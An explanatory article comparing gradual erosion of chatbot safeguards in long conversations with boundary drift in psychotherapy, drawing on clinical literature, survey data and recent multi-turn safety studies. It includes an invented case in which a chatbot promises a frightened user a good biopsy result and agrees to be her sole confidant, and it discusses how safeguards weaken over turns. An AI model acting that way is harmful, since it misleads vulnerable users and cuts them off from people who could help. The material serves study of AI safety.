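# Gradual boundary erosion in long chatbot conversations, and what psychotherapy ethics can teach about it

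## What counts as a boundary, a crossing and a violation?

Gradual boundary erosion is the loosening of a chatbot's limits over a long conversation, in steps so small that no single reply looks like the mistake. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text in response to the text before them. Developers build in safeguards, which limit what the chatbot will do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later updates aimed at risk that emerges over time. A similar pattern occurs in psychotherapy, where small departures from routine sometimes come before serious harm to a patient, and therapists have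 argued for decades about what to call each step.

Two invented sequences show the resemblance.

A therapist lets a session run twenty minutes over because the client is in crisis. The next few sessions run over too, though there is no crisis. The therapist then starts taking the client's calls at night, and a month later asks the client not to tell anyone about them.

A user waiting for a biopsy result tells a chatbot that she is frightened, and it comforts her. Several messages later, she asks whether she will be all right, and it promises that she will. Near the end of the conversation, she writes that she no longer wants to talk to her sister or her doctor, only to the chatbot, and it agrees to be the only one she confides in.

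Most people would defend the first step in each sequence and object to the last. We can use the clinical vocabulary to describe what changed in between.

### The clinical terms

The standard definitions come from *The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice*, a 1993 paper by the psychiatrists Gutheil and Gabbard. They were wary of defining a boundary at all, and compared the difficulty to Augustine's remark that he knew what time was as long as nobody asked him. In a 1999 Psychiatric Times article, *Clinical Concerns in Boundary Issues*, Gutheil condensed the idea to "the edge of appropriate behavior in a given situation".

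The frame is the set of standing arrangements that make the relationship a professional one. Gutheil and Gabbard describe it as an envelope around the therapist's role, made up of regular appointments, their length, the fee and the office. *Patient-Therapist Boundary Issues* (Gabbard, 2005) adds the therapist's conduct, which includes trying to help, not judging, and giving up their own gratification for the patient's sake. In the invented case, session length is part of the frame, and the therapist stepped outside it on the first day.

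That step was a boundary crossing, which is any departure from usual practice. Gutheil and Gabbard wanted the term to be "neither laudatory nor pejorative". A boundary violation is a crossing that does harm.

Usage has since shifted, which causes confusion. By 1998 the same two authors, in *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings*, were using "crossing" for departures that lead to productive work and "violation" for those that harm and exploit. Barnett and Hynes (2015), in *Boundaries and Multiple Relationships in Psychotherapy*, use both senses in one paragraph, first quoting a definition under which a crossing may or may not benefit the client, then reserving the word for departures that do no harm. The neutral 1993 sense works better for studying drift, because an observer can call a step a crossing before anyone knows where it led. If crossings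 are harmless by definition, then a long session that turns out to have started serious harm was never a crossing, and nobody can ask whether crossings lead to violations.

### Why the same act can help or harm

Whether a crossing does harm depends on context. In one of Gutheil and Gabbard's cases, an analyst agreed to attend a patient's wedding but then decided not to go, and later attended the funeral of the same patient's first child. The patient found both decisions supportive. But a gesture that most people would find benign may harm a patient who suffered severe boundary violations in childhood.

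Gutheil takes this point furthest in a 2008 Psychiatric Times article, *Boundary Concerns in Clinical Practice*. Following a patient into a public restroom would be very strange behaviour for a psychoanalyst, but it is good practice late in a behavioural treatment for fear of urinating in public, if the patient has consented. Gutheil complains that licensing boards ignore this context and work from a "list of forbidden acts". In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that safety tests for mental health chatbots mostly look for prohibited words in a single exchange, and so miss replies that would be fine once but are worrying the sixth time.

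Gutheil and Gabbard suggest that whether a crossing is harmful may depend on whether it is "discussed or discussable", and that talking a violation through often defuses it. Gutheil's example in the 2008 article is a therapist who, driving home through a blizzard, finds a patient struggling along on foot and offers a lift. The therapist does not continue the session in the car, asks about the ride at the next appointment, and writes down what happened and why. Gabbard offers a rough test based on this idea, which is that crossings tend to happen once and to be open to discussion, whereas violations tend to repeat and the therapist discourages talk about them.

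All of this is clinical judgement illustrated with cases. Gutheil and Gabbard measured nothing and ended by calling for empirical study. Still, the distinction between crossings and violations sorts the invented therapist's behaviour sensibly. Barnett and Hynes cite a longer session for a client in crisis as an acceptable crossing, and Gutheil contrasts an emergency extension with sessions that repeatedly run over because the therapist is so engrossed. The request for secrecy is worse than either kind of extension, because it prevents the conversation in which someone might have questioned the earlier steps.

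The chatbot's agreement to be the only confidant has much the same effect, since the sister and the doctor are the people most likely to object. Cheng and colleagues count a guarantee of safety or a suggestion of exclusivity as a breach, but not ordinary empathy. One of their simulated patients pleads with the chatbot to keep other authorities from knowing. The user wants the secret in that test and in the invented case, whereas the therapist wants it in the therapy case. Clinicians do not accept the patient's wishes as an excuse. Gutheil writes that patients initiate most transgressions but that the professional is always responsible for refusing.

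### Where the boundaries lie

Gutheil and Gabbard sort boundary problems into nine areas. For each area, the table gives an example from their article and its closest equivalent in a text conversation with a chatbot.

| Area | Example from therapy | Chatbot counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A therapist writes a stern letter to a patient's employer | Close: acting as doctor, partner or sole confidant |
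| Time | A psychiatrist holds sessions from 2 to 6 in the morning | Partial: no session to overrun, but a pull to keep talking |
| Place and space | Therapist and patient meet over lunch or talk in a parked car | Weak: at most, a move from one product to another |
| Money | A therapist lets unpaid bills mount | Partial: the company, not the chatbot, earns from use |
| Gifts and services | A patient fetches the therapist's lunch before each session | Weak |
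| Clothing | A therapist dresses seductively | None in text; an avatar at most |
| Language | A therapist uses first names or an intimate tone | Close: endearments, tone, forms of address |
| Self-disclosure | A therapist describes personal dreams or finances | Close in form: claims to feelings or a personal history |
| Physical contact | A therapist hugs a patient | None in text; role-play that describes touch comes nearest |

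Gutheil and Gabbard call role the essential area, and they test it by asking, "Is this what a therapist does?" The question also applies to a chatbot, but "assistant" is a much vaguer job than "therapist". A general-purpose chatbot may properly write a love letter and, an hour later, explain a blood test.

Therapy's boundaries around time and money apply less directly to chatbots. A therapist has a limited number of evenings, so taking a call at night uses scarce time and marks the patient as special. A chatbot answers at any hour, so a reply at night crosses no boundary. Financial interest is still a concern. Gutheil and Gabbard value the fee because it defines therapy as work, and some clinicians hold that it is the only material gratification a therapist should take from a patient. The parallel worry about a chatbot is that its developer profits from longer use. When OpenAI explained its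 Model Spec (the document that describes how its models should behave), it listed a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

Several signs that a therapist's supervisor would look for, such as a lunch or an unpaid bill, have no good equivalent in a text chat. Nearly all boundary problems in a chat involve role, language or self-disclosure. Unlike problems in a therapist's office, these at least leave a written record.

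### How a chatbot reads a conversation

Unlike a therapist, a language model by default remembers nothing between one reply and the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers from the company that makes Claude, calls the system "stateless", which means that the software around the model sends the whole conversation again each time. OpenAI's documentation describes the same basic arrangement. Anthropic's *Context windows* adds that each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. At turn thirty, the model is reading thirty messages from the user and twenty-nine of its own replies.

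Some services, however, store the conversation, so the programmer only has to send the new message. A model's context, the text it can take in at once, also has a maximum size. When a conversation exceeds that size, the software may summarise the early part or drop the oldest text.

The model's trained parameters stay fixed throughout the conversation. Only the text in its context changes, so if an earlier exchange weakens a limit, it must do so through that text, much of which the model wrote. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mundane example of a model's earlier text causing an error. A user asked for code that groups data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that belonged only to the old method, which caused a bug. When its earlier reply was removed from the context, it wrote correct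 code. Huang and colleagues call this "context pollution", and they found that style carries forward along with errors.

Anthropic relied on the same property in a test it described in December 2025. Its researchers gave newer Claude models the first part of real conversations that older models had conducted, some of them badly, and asked the newer models to continue. Anthropic says this is hard because the newer model takes the earlier replies for its own and tends to stay in line with them. The technique works because a programmer can put any reply into the history, including one the model never wrote. Researchers can therefore change a chatbot's earlier replies and observe the effect, which they can't do with a therapist.

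Safeguards come from three places, all covered in Anthropic's description of its own. In training, the developer rewards the model for appropriate replies until they become its usual behaviour. A system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, adds guidance for the particular product, and on recent Claude models a programmer can add further instructions partway through the conversation. A classifier, a smaller AI system outside the model, scans the conversation and, in Anthropic's case, shows a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. A long history could affect these safeguards differently. Training and instructions work only through how the model reads the conversation, and the instructions make up a smaller share of that text as it grows. The classifier also reads the conversation but doesn't write the replies.

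### Three things that "erosion" can mean

A chatbot might break a limit at turn forty that it kept at turn four because it had more chances to fail, because the user asked for something harder, or because the earlier conversation weakened the limit. Only the last is erosion in the strict sense, and each calls for a different remedy, so later sections test these explanations separately.

The chance of at least one bad reply rises with the length of a conversation, even if the safeguard stays equally strong throughout. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to withstand multi-turn attacks, includes the calculation in a proof. If the chance of a bad reply is at least *p* at every turn until one occurs, then the chance of at least one in *T* turns is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. With *p* at one per cent, that comes to 18 per cent over twenty turns and 63 per cent over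 a hundred.

We can check for this using what statisticians call the hazard, the risk of failing at each step among conversations that have not failed yet. A flat hazard fits the more-chances account. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) plots the hazard for a test in which models had to keep waiting, one simulated minute at a time, before eating. GPT-4o-mini's hazard stayed low and nearly flat, apart from occasional late spikes under some personas. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite tended to fail in the first two or three minutes, after which the risk fell. Llama-3.1-8B had an early peak and then a second rise from about minute fourteen. The test is very different from a mental health conversation, but it shows that no single hazard curve fits all models.

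A rising hazard still does not prove that a boundary has weakened, because users tend to ask for more as a conversation goes on. In the invented case, asking for a promise that the biopsy will be fine is a bigger request than asking for comfort. If the chatbot would have made the same promise in reply to an opening message, its boundary did not erode. The tests by Cheng and colleagues have this problem because their simulated patients start with everyday stress and work up to the boundary. The turn at which a model first fails therefore reflects both the length of the conversation and the difficulty of the request. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, makes the same point about reasoning tasks, where falling accuracy may only mean that the later questions were harder.

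To tell whether a conversation has weakened a model's limit, an experimenter has to make the same request twice, once after the conversation and once with no conversation before it. The difference between the two rates of compliance is the history effect. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, measured it on nine commercial models with sixty questions that each invited a negative opinion about some class of institutions. Anthropic's Opus 5 answered 29.3 per cent of the time with no prior conversation, and 65.8 per cent of the time when it had just refused a more extreme version of the question. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7 per cent to 1.7 per cent. Putting a harmless factual question first lowered compliance in all nine models. These results show that a history can strengthen a limit as well as weaken it, but the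 requests were mild and the histories very short, so the figures should not be applied to dangerous requests or long conversations.

Şenol's experiments split the history further, keeping the user's messages but removing the model's replies. On 48 arithmetic problems revealed piece by piece, GPT-4o-mini solved 90 per cent without its earlier replies and 69 per cent with them. Removing the replies also shortens the text, so Şenol does not attribute the whole drop to their content.

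It is hard to send the same request late in one conversation and at the start of another, because a late request can depend on earlier messages. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of 8,133 real conversations with language models, gives the example of a user who sets out options, a budget and objections over several messages, then asks, "Which one would you pick?" On its own in a new conversation, that question is meaningless. A fair comparison has to restate the late request in full, including everything it implicitly refers to, so the wording will differ from what the user wrote.

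A chatbot is not always at fault when earlier messages change its later answers. If a user mentions at turn five that she has stopped eating, the chatbot should answer her question about fasting at turn twenty differently than it would answer someone who had not said this.

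## How do therapists move from small crossings to serious violations?

Clinicians have studied how serious violations develop by working backwards from cases that ended in sexual contact between therapist and patient. They found that the contact rarely happened suddenly. Michael Shelton, looking back on this work, writes that sexual violations come at the end of an extended process, except for rape, which is rare in therapy. Whether the early steps cause the later ones is disputed.

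### The usual sequence

The best-known description of the process comes from two psychiatrists, Robert Simon and Glen Gabbard, who both published on it in 1989. Gutheil and Gabbard summarise it in roughly these steps:

1. Therapist and patient switch from last names to first names.
2. Personal conversation starts to intrude on the clinical work.
3. The therapist begins to touch the patient, with a pat on the shoulder at first and hugs later.
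4. They make trips outside the office.
5. They hold sessions over lunch, sometimes with alcohol.
6. They go out to dinner.
7. They go to films or other social events.
8. They have sex.

Gutheil and Gabbard describe lunch as a common step toward serious violations. The therapist can still think of a session over lunch as therapy. Sessions over dinner often follow, and then dinners without a session.

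The order of the steps varies. Norris, Gutheil and Strasburger (2003) report in *This Couldn't Happen to Me* that the last step before sex is often the therapist confiding in the patient, which is closer to step 2 on the list. Some cases lead to financial violations instead of sexual ones. *This Couldn't Happen to Me* opens with a psychiatrist who, during a ten-year therapy, sold a patient two boats she had never seen and paid her $200 for a silver service appraised at $1,600. She ended up bankrupt. Simon (1992), in *Treatment Boundary Violations*, describes financial violations as particularly common.

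Many boundary crossings never lead to serious violations. Gutheil and Gabbard warn that even outright violations do not always end in sexual misconduct, and that juries and licensing boards tend to assume they do.

### One case from start to finish

Psychotherapy Networker's *The Slippery Slope* (2002) is a first-person account by a social worker writing under the pseudonym Susan Rowan. Over about two years, she went from treating a patient to paying the patient's rent and having a sexual relationship with her.

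In the summer of 1993, the psychiatric hospital where Rowan worked assigned her to give marital therapy to Cara, a mother of young twins. Cara had been admitted after a series of suicide attempts. Rowan thought Cara was bright and talented, and was intrigued by her diagnosis of dissociative identity disorder. She lengthened their meetings and took long walks with Cara in the hospital grounds. She also began to doubt that the other staff could keep Cara safe.

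Cara had already become a special case. Norris and colleagues find that therapists see a patient as special for reasons including beauty, fame and the difficulty of the treatment, and then exempt that patient from their usual rules. Therapists who ask for advice about such cases often begin, "I don't usually do this with my patients, but in this case…" The phrase suggests that the exception is easy to make because the therapist still follows the rule with other patients and can go on believing that she keeps it.

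Rowan was also trying to rescue Cara. Courtois notes in *Revisiting the Topic of Sexual Boundary Violations by Psychotherapists* that an extreme fear of suicide drives some rescues that later become sexual. When a patient really might die, almost any extra effort can look like ordinary care, and it is hard to tell how much is too much.

Rowan's job ended when Cara left the hospital. A week later Cara rang her office about a personal problem, and Rowan took the call. She describes this as "one of my first major boundary slips", although by then she had been making exceptions for Cara for months. She gave Cara her beeper number, and within a couple of months they were talking almost every day. Rowan told herself they were becoming friends.

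HMP Global Learning Network describes interviews by McNulty and colleagues with professionals who had crossed erotic boundaries. They had waited until they believed the patient's psychological problems were resolved, then stopped thinking of the person as a patient, and the usual limits seemed not to apply. Rowan also changed the label, but did so while Cara was still plainly unwell.

The payments show most clearly how Rowan judged each step against the one before it. When Cara said she had no money to feed her sons, Rowan rang social services for her, which Rowan regarded as advocacy. Some weeks later Cara asked for grocery money. Rowan was uneasy about handing over cash, so she took a shopping list and delivered five full bags. The groceries seemed cautious compared with cash, but they were a big step up from a phone call to social services. After that, paying the rent and the gas and electricity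 bill was a larger version of something she already did. She then helped Cara find a better flat and paid the higher rent on that. The total reached $40,000 through a series of requests, each somewhat larger than the last.

The patient's expectations also change. In one of Gutheil and Gabbard's examples, a patient walked in while her therapist was pouring coffee, and he felt socially obliged to offer her some. She brought doughnuts to the next session. Gutheil and Gabbard also suggest that a patient whose therapist hugs them may conclude that the therapist will grant other wishes. Cara thanked Rowan effusively and sent her drawings, and as the payments grew, Cara put more effort into getting help and less into managing on her own.

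By this time Rowan had nobody who was likely to stop her. She had recently ended a ten-year relationship and was drinking alone at night. She had also left her family therapy supervisor for a new one, a charismatic psychiatrist. Over dinner, he told her that he was having an affair with a client and listed famous psychoanalysts who had done the same, which made the violation seem normal.

Therapists tend to stop consulting colleagues just when they need to. Norris and colleagues knew of a senior therapist who refused to have a case reviewed because he already knew the consultant would say the relationship was wrong and should end. Secrecy can draw the patient in too. One patient told them she had sensed "something wrong" in her therapy and had felt closer to the therapist because they were in it together. Rowan lists hiding things from colleagues as one of the warning signs. In her account,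 the hospital began asking questions only after Cara reported her.

Rowan and Cara were having lunch together, playing tennis and taking an art class before anything sexual happened. The sexual contact lasted about a month. Rowan knew it was wrong, and they agreed to stop. But the payments and the dependence went on, and Cara's demands increased. When Rowan stopped returning her calls, Cara left a message saying she could ruin Rowan.

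According to Gutheil's 2008 Psychiatric Times article, a therapist who has committed one violation may believe that the only option is to continue, because stopping could provoke a complaint about what has already happened. The fear is realistic, since patients are most likely to file a complaint when the therapist ends the relationship, as the psychologist Andrea Celenza writes in *Rehabilitation of Sexual Boundary Transgressors* (Psychiatric Times, 2008). Gutheil answers that stopping at least spares the patient further harm. Rowan eventually set a date for ending all contact, and when it came, Cara reported the sexual relationship. Rowan lost her job, and the licensing board revoked her licence for two years. Cara went on harming herself and had even less faith that the profession could help her.

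Rowan wrote this about seven years after losing her job, and had studied the professional literature on boundary violations as part of her retraining. She probably learned to see her story as a slippery slope from that literature, so her account is weak evidence for the slippery slope theory. But the phone calls, the shopping bags and the rent are less likely to be products of hindsight.

### Who commits violations

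It would be convenient if the therapists who did this were all predators. In a 2016 book, Gabbard sorts them into four groups, which Hook and Devereux (2018), in *Sexual boundary violations*, list:

- **Psychotic disorders:** the therapist has lost touch with reality.
- **Predatory psychopathy and paraphilias:** the therapist exploits patients knowingly, often more than one.
- **Lovesickness:** the therapist believes that the two of them are in love.
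- **Masochistic surrender:** the therapist gives in to a patient's demands, even at great personal cost.

Gradual drift occurs mostly in the last two groups, and Rowan seems to belong to both. She told Cara that she was falling in love with her, and she kept paying until she was close to financial collapse. A predator may take the same steps on purpose, so we can't infer a therapist's intent from the sequence alone.

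Celenza has worked on more than 75 cases and finds that the most common offender is a therapist who commits a sexual violation once. Typically he is a man in mid-career who works alone and is treating a difficult patient at a very stressful time in his life. The violation more often follows a stalled treatment in which the therapist feels he is failing than mutual attraction from the start. One therapist told Celenza that he had not known how to help his patient but had known how to seduce her.

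In her earlier 1998 research, she looked for precursors in the therapist's own history. Hook and Devereux's summary of it includes long-standing problems with self-esteem, unresolved anger at authority, and a parent who crossed boundaries covertly. Two more precursors arise during therapy. Some therapists cannot tolerate a patient's hostility, and some come to dislike the patient, find this unacceptable in themselves, and turn the dislike into love.

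One-time offenders may make up a smaller share of all offending therapists than of Celenza's cases, which are not a random sample. Licensing boards and professional bodies usually request evaluations like hers after ruling on a complaint, often to decide whether the therapist can return to practice. Her cases therefore probably leave out therapists whom nobody reported and some whom a board considered beyond help.

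Norris and colleagues focus on circumstances. They see many violations during a midlife or late-life crisis, but newer therapists can also be vulnerable because they have an empty schedule or are too eager to please. Retirement, job loss, illness and even promotion can unsettle a therapist, and an ill therapist who is afraid of dying may look to a patient for comfort. Lonely therapists may be tempted to confide in patients, many of whom readily comfort them because they grew up looking after other people's feelings. Some therapists can't bear the distress or rage that follows a refusal. Very senior therapists may believe they have enough control to take risks.

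Hook and Devereux describe a family doctor who had several of these problems at once. He was in his late fifties, unhappily married and worried about retirement, with nobody to confide in. He began telling a depressed patient about his family difficulties, which resembled hers. He then booked her more appointments than she medically needed so that they could talk, and later they met outside the surgery. He felt conflicted from the start and tried several times to end the relationship. When he finally did, she complained. Nobody had raised concerns about him before.

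These factors do not predict much on their own. Norris and colleagues drew them from earlier literature and cases they had advised on, without comparing offenders with other therapists. Many therapists get ill, divorce or work alone without exploiting anyone, and Celenza concedes that a midlife crisis cannot be the whole explanation. The lists are more useful for recognizing when a therapist should be careful. Norris and colleagues think boundary problems come up for every clinician, so they reject the idea that the profession could solve the problem by expelling a few "bad apples".

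### How common sexual violations are

Most of the figures come from anonymous questionnaires sent to therapists. Ken Pope, a psychologist who ran several of these surveys, collected eight national U.S. surveys in *Sex Between Therapists and Clients* (2001). The last two columns give the share of male and female therapists who reported sex with a client.

| Published | Profession | Sample | Response rate | Men | Women |
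|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Psychologists | 1,000 | 70% | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| 1979 | Psychologists | 1,000 | 48% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| 1986 | Psychologists | 1,000 | 58.5% | 9.4% | 2.5% |
| 1986 | Psychiatrists | 5,574 | 26% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| 1987 | Psychologists | 1,000 | 46% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 1988 | Psychologists | 1,000 | 39.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| 1989 | Psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers | 4,800 | 56.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
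| 1994 | Social workers | 1,000 | 45.3% | 3.6% | 0.5% |

The pooled surveys give a rate of about 4.4 per cent, or 7 per cent of men and 1.5 per cent of women. In a British survey of 1,000 psychologists, which Hook and Devereux date to 1992, 3.5 per cent of the 581 respondents admitted a sexual violation, and 22.7 per cent had treated a patient who had been sexually involved with an earlier therapist. The second figure can be much higher than the first because one offender may harm several patients, and a patient may later see several therapists.

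Pope calculates that self-reports in the American surveys fell by about 10 per cent a year. Therapists may have been offending less, but they may also have become less willing to admit it, even anonymously, as more states made it a crime. In most of these surveys at least half of the therapists did not reply, and those who had offended had good reason not to.

Reported rates of sexual contact depend heavily on whether a survey asks about former clients. In the 1987 survey, 3.6 per cent of men reported sex with a client, but 14 per cent reported it with a former client. For women, the figures were 0.4 and 8 per cent. Hook and Devereux point out that some therapists end treatment in order to start a relationship, so a survey that asks only about current clients can miss violations that grew out of smaller crossings during therapy. Such a survey would have missed Rowan, whose sexual contact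 with Cara began after her professional role had ended.

Recent data are limited. *Psychotherapists' attitudes to intimate and informal behaviour towards clients* (Vesentini et al., 2020) surveyed therapists in Flanders, of whom 786 (39.8 per cent) replied. AIPC's *Counselling and intimate relationships with clients*, a summary for counsellors, cites results that the same group published in 2022, apparently from this survey. In those results, more than 70 per cent of the therapists had felt attracted to a client and about 3 per cent had acted on such feelings, so attraction by itself is a poor warning sign.

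Clemens, Brähler and Fegert (2021), in *#patientstoo*, asked patients instead. They surveyed a random sample of 2,503 people in Germany in early 2020 (response rate 44.1 per cent). In the survey, 2.2 per cent of women and 0.8 per cent of men reported sexual contact with a healthcare professional during treatment. Seven people said the professional was a psychotherapist. Clemens and colleagues note that only 7 to 10 per cent of Germans have ever had psychotherapy, which would be about 175 to 250 people in a sample of this size. Seven cases would then be roughly 3 or 4 per cent of them.

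This rate is similar to the one therapists report, but we would expect it to be much lower because each therapist treats many patients over a career. If 3 per cent of therapists each became involved with one patient, only a tiny fraction of patients would be affected. The German result may mean that therapists under-report or that some offend repeatedly. It could also be partly due to chance or to the question's wording, which counted groping as sexual contact.

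Courtois, citing a 2017 article by Gabbard, gives a figure of about 10 per cent, and *Therapeutic border violations in psychotherapy* (2022), an Austrian survey of 330 therapists, opens with the same figure as background. This is well above the pooled American rate and the British and Flemish results. Only the men in the earliest American surveys reported a similar rate.

### Why the professional stays responsible

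Cara asked for help with groceries, rent and bills, and in the end she threatened Rowan. Rowan still writes that it was her own responsibility, "not hers [Cara's]", to know the norms of the profession and keep to them. This is also the clinical rule, which Gutheil bases on the fact that a professional code binds the therapist but not the patient. Both may be competent adults, and both may have contributed to what happened, but he adds that studying the patient's part does not mean blaming the patient.

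Consent does not change this. Patients come to therapy in distress, and treatment tends to stir up feelings they once had about a parent or another powerful figure, which therapists call transference. Celenza argues that this makes a patient's consent moot, even when the patient wants the relationship. In the German survey, about half of those who were adults at the time said they had consented. *Dealing with sexual boundary violation in mental healthcare institutions by government policies*, a paper on Flanders, observes that patients often ultimately experience seemingly consensual contact as unwanted or forced.

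The harm is severe enough to explain why the rule has no exceptions. Pope cites a study of 958 patients who had been sexually involved with a therapist. It suggested that about 90 per cent were harmed, and that only 17 per cent of those recovered fully. About 14 per cent of the patients attempted suicide.

Therapists can follow the rule without being cold. Norris and colleagues advise refusing the request and then exploring why the patient made it. In one of Gutheil and Gabbard's cases, a patient threw herself at her therapist's feet and seized his hand. He gently told her that this was interesting but not therapy, and asked her to go back to her chair. They then talked about what had happened. Another patient spent over a year pressing her therapist to call her by her first name. The therapist kept declining and asking why she wanted it. The patient later recovered memories of sexual abuse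 in her family, where boundaries had been badly blurred, and said that using last names had helped her trust the therapist.

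## Do small crossings cause the serious violations?

The clinical account of drift comes almost entirely from cases that ended badly. According to Gutheil's 1999 Psychiatric Times article, it began when clinicians who assessed, treated or testified for sexually exploited patients noticed that other boundary problems had almost always come before or alongside the sex. They were probably right, but a therapist who hugged a patient once, decided it was a mistake and continued the treatment had no reason to meet these clinicians. We can therefore use their cases to estimate how many violators had crossed earlier boundaries, but not how many therapists who cross a boundary go on to commit a violation.

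The psychiatrist Jerome Kroll makes this objection in *Boundary Violations* (2001). He accepts Gabbard's observation that gradual erosion comes before most sexual relationships with patients. Some sort of approach nearly has to come first. But he asks how many therapists routinely cross boundaries and never exploit anyone. For example, he asks what percentage of therapists and patients who use first names never go on to sex or any other exploitation.

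### Why looking back misleads

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that 2 per cent of therapists commit serious misconduct, that 90 per cent of those had earlier minor crossings, and that 50 per cent of all other therapists had minor crossings too. Out of 1,000 therapists, we would then have:

| | Minor crossings | No minor crossings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violators | 18 | 2 | 20 |
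| Other therapists | 490 | 490 | 980 |
| All therapists | 508 | 492 | 1,000 |

In the same group of 1,000 therapists, an expert witness who sees only violators finds earlier crossings in 18 cases out of 20, while a supervisor who sees only therapists with crossings is looking at 508 people, of whom 18, or about 3.5 per cent, are violators.

Crossings are still informative in this example. Only 2 of the 492 therapists without crossings are violators (0.4 per cent), so those who cross are nearly nine times as likely to be violators. Even so, only 18 of the 508 who cross are violators (3.5 per cent), because serious misconduct is rare and minor crossings are common. If only 5 per cent of non-violators had crossed the boundary, the 18 violators would be among 67 people, or 27 per cent. A supervisor can therefore infer much more from a rare crossing than from a common one.

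Gutheil and Gabbard saw part of this problem in 1993, when they warned that crossings need not lead to sexual misconduct and that one can find smoke without fire. But in the same sentence they claimed that "smoke usually leads to fire", which their evidence does not support. Their cases show that when misconduct occurs, crossings have usually come before it. In the invented example, crossings came first in 90 per cent of misconduct cases, but 3.5 per cent of cases with crossings led to misconduct.

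The mistake has affected disciplinary cases. In a Massachusetts case that Gutheil and Gabbard describe, the state board wrote that an undisputed level of intimacy between doctor and patient "supports the inference of sexual relations". The doctor was eventually exonerated. Their 1998 paper, *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings*, describes a psychiatrist who was asked by a patient for the names of some local churches and included his own in the list. An expert witness told the licensing board that this fell below the minimum standard of care, since the patient would probably choose the psychiatrist's church and then "they could be sitting next to each other". Gutheil and Gabbard call this a "domino theory", in which each step only might lead to the next and nobody considers that the doctor or the patient could act differently.

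### What surveys of therapists show

To replace the invented figures with real ones, we need to know how common crossings are among therapists in general. Borys and Pope (1989), in *Dual Relationships between Therapist & Client*, sent questionnaires to 4,800 American psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers. They asked a random half how ethical various behaviours were, and asked the other half how many of their own clients they had engaged in each behaviour with. They report a 49 per cent return rate, lower than the 56.5 per cent in Pope's later table of surveys. The answers about therapists' own conduct came from 1,021 practising therapists.

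Five of the 1,021 therapists reported sex with a current client, and about 40 reported sex with a former client. These numbers are consistent with Borys's 1988 doctoral dissertation, which compared 44 "offenders" (therapists who admitted sex with a client) with other therapists. For 40 of the offenders, the sex had happened after therapy ended.

Even if all 44 therapists had disclosed personal stresses to a client, they would make up only 11 per cent of the roughly 397 who had done so. The table gives this maximum for several crossings.

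| Behaviour with at least one client | Therapists reporting it | Highest possible share who were offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a gift worth under $10 | 85% | 5% |
| Disclosed details of current personal stresses | 39% | 11% |
| Became friends after therapy ended | 30% | 14% |
| Went out to eat after a session | 12% | 37% |
| Invited clients to a personal party or social event | 7% | 60% |

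The true shares are lower unless every offender had done the thing in question. For gifts and self-disclosure, even the maximum shares mean that most therapists who did these things had not had sex with a client, at least going by the sexual contact that therapists admitted. The maximum shares are higher for meals and parties, so these figures cannot rule out Gutheil and Gabbard's concern about lunch, which they singled out as a common step toward sex.

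Schoener (1998), a psychologist who had consulted on more than 3,000 cases of sexual misconduct by professionals, writes that self-disclosure is by far the most common boundary violation to precede sex with a client. That may well be true, but about two in five therapists in the survey had disclosed current personal stresses to a client, so a supervisor who treated every disclosure as a warning sign would mostly flag therapists who would not go on to have sex with a client.

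Schoener also reports that Borys combined several crossings into a scale of social involvement, which included personal disclosures, meals, parties, open houses and friendships after therapy. The scale correctly classified 55 per cent of the offenders and 79.4 per cent of the others. At those rates, it would flag about 24 offenders and about 201 others among the 1,021 therapists. Flagged therapists would be more likely to be offenders (roughly 11 per cent, compared with 4 per cent of the whole group and 2.5 per cent of those not flagged), but most of them would not be.

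Schoener thinks the scale should have identified more of the offenders. Most of them had relationships with former clients, and becoming friends with a former client was one of the items, so he would have expected them to score high. Even with this advantage, the scale missed 45 per cent of them, which counts against the idea that sociable, informal therapists are dangerous.

Schoener does not mention that the survey measures a therapist's general style, whereas the clinical theory is about what happens within one relationship. Borys and Pope asked therapists what proportion of their clients they had done each thing with. A therapist who invites every client to the clinic's open house gets the top rating for that item. Susan Rowan, the social worker who ended up paying her patient's rent, made her exceptions for one patient, so she would have answered "few clients" for each one. Some of the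 meals and disclosures may also have involved different clients from the sex, or come after it, since Borys and Pope did not ask about the order of events.

Like the other surveys, this one depends on what therapists were willing to admit. Borys and Pope note that some may also have read the question as covering only current clients. If therapists hid having sex with clients but admitted having lunch with them, the survey would understate the link between the two.

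The kind of crossing seems to matter more than the number. In Borys and Pope's results, female therapists reported more "incidental involvements", such as accepting a gift or an invitation to a special occasion, while male therapists reported more social involvements and more sex with clients. If every kind of crossing led toward sex with clients, we might expect the women to have reported more of it, but they reported less. This is only a comparison between two large groups, which differ in many other ways.

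The evidence on touch is similar. Gutheil and Gabbard list touching among the steps toward sex, but Horton, Clance and colleagues (1995), in *Touch in Psychotherapy*, write that surveys of therapists don't support the assumption that appropriate touch leads to erotic touch. Schoener adds that psychoanalysts touch patients very little, yet some have sex with them, while many therapists who work through the body have no such problem. A 1980 study by Holroyd and Brodsky, described in an article on The Jung Page, is more useful. It found that therapists who touched patients of the opposite sex but not patients of the same sex had a significantly higher risk of sexual contact. These therapists were making exceptions for some patients rather than following a habit with all of them, which is closer to what the clinical cases describe.

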